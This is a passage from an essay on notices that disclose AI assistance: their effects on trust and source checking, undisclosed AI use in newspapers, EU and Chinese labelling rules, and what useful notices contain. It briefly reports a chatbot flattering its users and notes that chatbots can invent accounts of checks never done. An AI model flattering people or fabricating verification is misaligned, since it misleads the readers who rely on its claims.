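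Some research seems to show the opposite. A survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a similar result for health messages. In both cases, people rated how persuasive the text seemed, whereas Gallegos and colleagues measured how much readers' views changed. A reader can rate an argument as weak because AI wrote it and still be partly persuaded by it.

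Even a warning that describes an AI's specific flaws may leave people's views open to its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices on a chatbot that flattered its users, with 2,610 participants. A basic notice that the system was AI did not significantly change how people saw it. Notices that described its sycophancy made it seem less objective, but had a limited effect on whether people followed its advice. The participants were talking to a chatbot rather than reading a finished text, so many probably knew it was AI without the notice.

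### The urge to check

A notice that barely lowers belief could still be useful if it led readers to check what they read. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, tested this with 40 people, who each read 12 short news articles that ChatGPT had edited or largely written. The first four had no notice. The other eight had either a one-line notice about AI's role or a detailed one with a list of what AI had done, a promise of human review and an address for reporting errors. After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source.

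Six people missed or didn't read at least one notice, even though it appeared at the top of the article and the researchers had told them to read it. Prajod and colleagues left these six people out of the results. Everyday readers would presumably miss notices more often, especially those at the bottom of a page.

| Notice | Trust in the article (3–15) | Sources checked per article | Would subscribe |
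|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.26 | 0.31 | 50% |
| One line | 10.43 | 0.42 | 44% |
| Detailed | 9.94 | 0.46 | 28% |

Readers checked more sources with either kind of notice, but their trust fell only with the detailed one. The fall was statistically significant only for lifestyle articles, where average trust dropped from 9.94 to 9.18, and there was no fall for political articles. Readers also seemed less willing to subscribe to an outlet that used detailed notices, although about two thirds preferred them.

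The study is too small to settle any of this. Judging by the subscription rates, only 16 people saw the one-line notices and 18 saw the detailed ones. The order of the articles may also have affected the result on checking. Everyone read the articles without notices first, and the researchers had told them that tokens were limited, so people may have saved tokens early on and used them later regardless of the notices. Eight participants said that they had checked an article because it was the last one.

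Readers may also check sources more often for reasons other than doubt. When Prajod and colleagues asked people why they had looked at a source, 22 mentioned interest in the topic and 19 mentioned trust. A check in this study meant seeing the headline and logo of the original news story, which would be little help to someone who suspected a particular date was wrong.

### Telling true claims from false ones

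Like the general warnings that chatbots display, a notice on the volunteer's page applies to every date in the table. It could therefore make readers trust all the dates less without helping them tell which ones are wrong.

Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on both true and false headlines. The label lowered accuracy ratings by similar amounts for both. Without labels, participants rated true headlines about 1.3 points more accurate than false ones. The label left that gap much the same, so readers were no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

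Discounting can still be sensible if texts with a notice really are less accurate. Let $p$ be the share of all claims that are true, $n_T$ the share of true claims that carry a notice, and $n_F$ the share of false claims that do. The chance that a claim with a notice is true is:

$$\frac{p\,n_T}{p\,n_T+(1-p)\,n_F}$$

Suppose 90 per cent of claims are true, and notices of AI assistance appear on 30 per cent of the true claims and 60 per cent of the false ones. A claim with a notice then has an 82 per cent chance of being true, and a claim without one has a 94 per cent chance. Readers would be right to lower their belief in a claim by 8 points if it has a notice and raise it by 4 if it doesn't. If notices were equally common on true and false claims, both chances would stay at 90 per cent and readers would have no reason to adjust their belief.

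Altay and Gilardi put AI labels on equal shares of true and false headlines, so a label gave no information about truth. Their experiment shows that people trust labelled text less anyway, but it can't show whether this would help or harm them on a real website. That depends on which authors add notices. If careful authors disclose their use of AI and careless ones don't, readers who trust labelled text less will doubt the more careful authors.

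The best evidence on whether labels help readers tell true claims from false ones comes from a study of images. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union 24 social media posts, each with a caption and a picture. Half the captions made true claims, and half of the true and half of the false captions came with AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on all the AI-generated pictures, and the last saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. Participants judged whether each claim was true.

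The researchers measured discrimination with a standard statistic:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of true claims a person believes and $F$ the share of false claims. The function $z$ converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a $d'$ of zero means that the person can't tell true claims from false ones. The average $d'$ was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. Given how cautious participants were overall, this roughly corresponds to believing 41 per cent of true claims and 24 per cent of false ones without labels, and 40 and 25 per cent with them. The decline is tiny and only just statistically significant, but the result doesn't support the hope that labels make people think harder about whether a claim is true.

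Labels made people more accurate on some posts and less accurate on others, and the effects largely cancelled out. People correctly rejected 84.9 per cent of false claims with AI pictures when the picture had a label, and 82.1 per cent when it didn't. But labels made people less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, even in the group where a third of the labels were wrong.

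Some of this doubt is reasonable. A photograph is evidence that an event happened, so a reader who learns that AI made the picture loses a reason to believe the caption. A sentence about someone's birthday provides no such evidence, whoever wrote it, so readers may react less strongly to a notice on plain text than these results suggest.

Labelling claims by whether they are true would avoid the confusion, but someone has to check them first. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that people considered "AI-generated" labels more helpful than "False" or "Misleading" ones for understanding how an image was made. An "AI-generated" label can establish only how content was made, so Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI content as false, not just as AI-generated.

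### Text without a notice

Notices on some pages may also change how people judge pages without them. Research on fact-checking has found that when only some items carry a warning, people find the rest more believable. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that this "implied truth effect" persists even when researchers explain how they chose the items to label. The formula above shows why this response can be reasonable: if false claims usually get a warning, a missing warning is evidence that a claim is true.

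The evidence is mixed on whether AI notices cause an implied truth effect, in which labelling some items makes unlabelled ones more believable. Altay and Gilardi found no sign of it in either of their experiments. In the second, ratings of unlabelled headlines rose by 0.04 points when other headlines had labels, with a confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.11. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that false claims with unlabelled photographs became more believable, but true ones did not. An implied truth effect should have raised belief in both. The researchers suggest that labels may instead have drawn people's attention to AI fakes and away from older tricks, such as real photographs with misleading captions.

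How much a notice of AI assistance lowers trust in an author can also depend on what readers believe about the other texts they see. In an earlier experiment that the EEG paper describes, people read Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Telling them that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in the host only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. If AI assistance becomes so common that readers assume it everywhere, disclosing it may reduce their trust in an author much less.

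For now, readers mostly can't spot AI assistance. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, 39 per cent of people who saw no label thought a human had written the AI-generated message, 31 per cent thought it was AI, and the rest were unsure. In the LinkedIn study, researchers altered real posts with AI, left them unlabelled, and found no significant effect on readers' trust. They also warn that prompts which add new material can make a post seem more credible although nobody has verified the additions. If a volunteer let a chatbot fill in the missing birthdays and published the page without a notice, the page would probably seem more credible too.

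## Who discloses AI use and what the notice leaves out

Most readers of AI-assisted text never see a notice that AI was used, and the clearest evidence of this comes from newspapers. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. They ran each article through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 9.1 per cent of the articles, a little over half of them as wholly AI-generated and the rest as a mix of human and AI writing.

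The researchers then took 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and looked for any mention of AI. Seven had one. Only 14 of the 200 newspapers had a public policy on AI, of which 12 allowed it and two banned it. (The text of the paper says 12 had a policy, apparently leaving out the bans.)

The true share of flagged articles with a notice may be a little higher than 3.5 per cent. Taking one article per newspaper gives little weight to large chains, and at least one chain, Advance Publications, discloses AI use in its weather reports, most of which Pangram flagged. But if 3.5 per cent is about right, readers can infer almost nothing from a missing notice. It lowers the chance that AI helped with an article only from 9.1 per cent to about 8.8 per cent.

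All of this depends on the detector, Pangram, whose makers are among the paper's co-authors. The company reports a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent on news, while an outside study found 0.08 per cent. Russell and colleagues also ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, hardly any of which could have been written with ChatGPT, and it wrongly flagged five, or 0.1 per cent. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged articles would be false alarms. The rate could be higher for formulaic local news, such as weather reports, than for opinion pieces in national papers. In a sample of articles, a second detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98 per cent of Pangram's human labels but only 78 per cent of its AI labels.

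A flag also doesn't show what the AI did. Some of the mixed articles may have had only a grammar check, which many readers wouldn't expect a newspaper to mention.

Wholly AI-generated articles are a more serious matter. When Russell and colleagues checked 100 of them by hand, 41 contained at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong date, compared with 5 of 100 articles labelled human. If those rates held across the whole collection, AI-generated articles, which make up about 5 per cent of the total, would account for about a third of the articles with a hallucinated claim, excluding mixed articles. Part of the gap may be due to differences between newspapers, since small local papers used AI more and probably have fewer editors. Even so, an honest notice of AI use would have been useful to readers.

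Pictures and video on social media also often lack labels. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in which researchers uploaded AI-made content that still carried standard data identifying it as such. The platforms labelled 61 per cent of it. They had labelled only 33 per cent of the deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) that experts identified in the audit's high-risk categories. These figures measure how often platforms add labels, not how often authors disclose AI use.

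### Why authors stay silent

An author who discloses AI use loses some trust for certain, while one who conceals it loses trust only if someone finds out. Let $d$ be the cost of disclosing, $e$ the cost of being exposed, and $p$ the chance of exposure. An author who cares only about trust does better to stay silent when:

$$p<\frac{d}{e}$$

The experiments on exposure found that authors lose more trust when their AI use is exposed than when they disclose it. If they lose twice as much, staying silent loses less trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 50 per cent. If the chance is only 2 per cent, exposure would have to lose them more than 50 times as much trust as disclosure for disclosing to be the better choice. Since readers can rarely tell that AI wrote a text, the chance is probably low for most authors.

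The risk of concealing AI use is higher for people who publish often. If each article carries a 2 per cent chance of exposure, someone who conceals AI use in 50 articles has a 64 per cent chance of being exposed at least once, and readers may then doubt the other 49. A guest writer with a single article has much less to lose. This fits Russell and colleagues' findings from three national newspapers, where Pangram flagged 4.6 per cent of opinion pieces but 0.7 per cent of other articles. Guest contributors wrote most of the flagged opinion pieces, and veteran columnists almost none. The researchers' simpler explanation is that guests lack a newsroom's editors and support.

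Some authors don't think their use of AI needs disclosing. LeeYouk interviewed a creator of finance posts who had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout without disclosing it. The creator considered the edits minor, and also worried that viewers who saw an AI label would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. This is one person's account, but the worry is reasonable, since readers of headlines took "AI-generated" to mean that AI had done everything.

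Authors can also fail to disclose AI use because they don't know about it. In one article that Pangram labelled as human-written, a quotation about a grant for school grounds appeared to be AI-generated. The reporter probably received it that way.

### The rules at the end of 2026

Laws can change this calculation by adding a fine to the other consequences of exposure. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires anyone who publishes text to inform the public "on matters of public interest" to disclose any use of AI to generate or manipulate it. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

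National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed many of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, but not the duty to disclose AI-written text. The amendment also gave companies whose AI generators were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to give their output machine-readable marks, which readers normally can't see.

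The duty to disclose has large exceptions. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the duty doesn't apply to individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, or to platforms that only host what others post. The volunteer's page of birthdays and most forum comments would therefore need no notice.

Professional publishers have a different exception. They need no notice if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it. Under the Commission's guidelines, the reviewer must know the subject and check the substance, including the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice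 can settle what the Act means.

This exception makes some sense, because an article that a competent person has checked is less likely to contain a confident falsehood. Readers still can't assume that a notice means nobody properly checked the text. That would be true if every publisher followed the rule and labelled nothing else, but a careful publisher may also label checked articles, and a careless one may leave the notice off unchecked ones.

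China's rules cover more people. Under AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English version of rules in force since September 2025, anyone who posts AI-generated content on an online platform must declare it and use the platform's label. The measures make no exception for text that a person has reviewed. Platforms must also look for hidden marks in the file and add one of three notices:

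| What the platform has found | What the notice tells readers |
|---|---|
| A hidden mark in the file | The content is AI-generated |
| No mark, but the user declares AI use | It might be AI-generated |
| No mark or declaration, but other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated |

Unlike a plain label, these notices show how strong the evidence of AI use is, but they do not show whether the content is true.

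China has tightened enforcement of AI labelling. *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (申, 2026) reports that short-video platforms have refused to publish unlabelled AI videos since 14 June 2026. The label must appear within the first three seconds and take up at least 5 per cent of the picture's width. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that the authorities removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content and acted against 49,000 accounts. That campaign also targeted impersonation, false information and violent material, so the figures don't show how many posts lacked a label.

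Stricter enforcement also leads to false accusations. 上游新闻's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026) reports that a user sued a platform in the Beijing Internet Court for treating original work as unlabelled AI content. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, a platform that screened ten million human-made posts would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

Platforms and publishers also have disclosure rules. According to LeeYouk, TikTok and YouTube require uploaders to disclose realistic AI-generated content, and Meta combines users' declarations with technical signals. These rules mainly cover pictures and video, so they do little for a reader who wants to know where a sentence came from.

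The *Michigan Daily* bans generative AI in everything it produces, and its editors can fire staff who use it. Russell and colleagues quote another newspaper policy that lets journalists use AI if they verify the output and tell readers about the AI use "and its limitations". A notice that followed this policy would be more useful than most, because it would have to describe what could be wrong with the text.

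### One comment with three notices

Suppose someone on a forum asks for Kalai's birthday, and a member replies, "It's 15 June," with no notice of AI use. The member may have copied the date from a chatbot, and the missing notice is only weak evidence against this because so few people disclose AI use. A reader might still assume that the member knows Kalai or has looked up the date, since people don't usually invent an exact birthday for a stranger.

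The member could instead write, "It's 15 June. (Written with AI assistance.)" Nobody needs help to phrase a reply that short, so the reader can guess that the date came from a chatbot. In a longer comment, the same notice would leave AI's role unclear. The EU's official icons would clarify it a little. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) describes one icon for content that AI created entirely, without human editorial control, and another for human work that AI has altered. But the icon for altered work wouldn't show whether AI had changed a comma or a date.

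A full account might read:

> It's 15 June, according to DeepSeek-V3 with web search off. I first asked for his birthday and got 1 January. I thought it was in summer, so I opened a new chat, asked if he was born in June, and got 15 June. I haven't checked it anywhere else.

The reader can now see that the date is close to worthless. The model had no source to consult, and it gave two different answers. The month may have come from the member, who suggested June in the second question and had discarded an answer that didn't fit. The only remaining evidence is a vague memory of a summer birthday, and even if that memory is right, 15 June is only one of 92 possible days.

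Suppose another member gives a date in autumn and explains that a chatbot with web search found it on Kalai's own website, and that the member opened the page to confirm it. That date is very likely to be right. But the notice "written with AI assistance" would be accurate for both comments, and a reader who discounted them equally because of it would trust the first too much and the second too little.

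The most useful thing a short notice of AI use can include is what a person checked and where. Once someone has confirmed a date in a reliable source, it hardly matters which model suggested it, how the user phrased the question or how many tries it took, though those details do matter when nobody has checked.

### Long notices and false ones

One objection is that nobody will write 50 words about how they got a three-word answer. Authors may also want to keep some details private. Another creator whom LeeYouk interviewed regarded prompts as creative work and didn't want to publish them. Readers may not reward the effort either, since people in the small news experiment seemed less willing to subscribe to an outlet with detailed notices.

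A useful notice can be much shorter than the full account, though. "From DeepSeek, not checked" would give the forum's readers most of what they need. The volunteer could add a source column to the table of birthdays and leave it blank for dates that came only from a chatbot. Unlike a notice at the bottom of the page, the column would show readers which dates to doubt. Adding it would take a lot of work only if the volunteer hadn't looked the dates up, and most of that work would be checking them.

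Authors can also lie, which is a harder problem. Anyone can write "checked against his website", and a chatbot can produce a detailed account of checks that never happened. Such an account might even make a false date more believable, as long explanations did with wrong exam answers. Requiring more detail would then put honest authors at a further disadvantage, because they would report the failed attempts and missing checks that dishonest authors left out.

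Technical marks are harder to fake, but they don't solve this problem. China's hidden labels identify the company that generated the content, but they are stored in the file, so they are lost when someone copies a sentence into a forum. LeeYouk also notes that signed records of how an image was made can be evidence of its origin but don't show that it is accurate.

A shared transcript is better than a notice because it can show the question and the answer, and often the model and any searches. But it can't show whether the author asked the same question in other chats and discarded the results. Only the chatbot company could confirm that, and only for its own chatbot.

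A link to a source requires the least trust in the author, because readers can open it and check whether the date is there. People in the experiment with medical questions usually didn't open links, though, and readers who do still have to consider whether the page copied a chatbot's guess.
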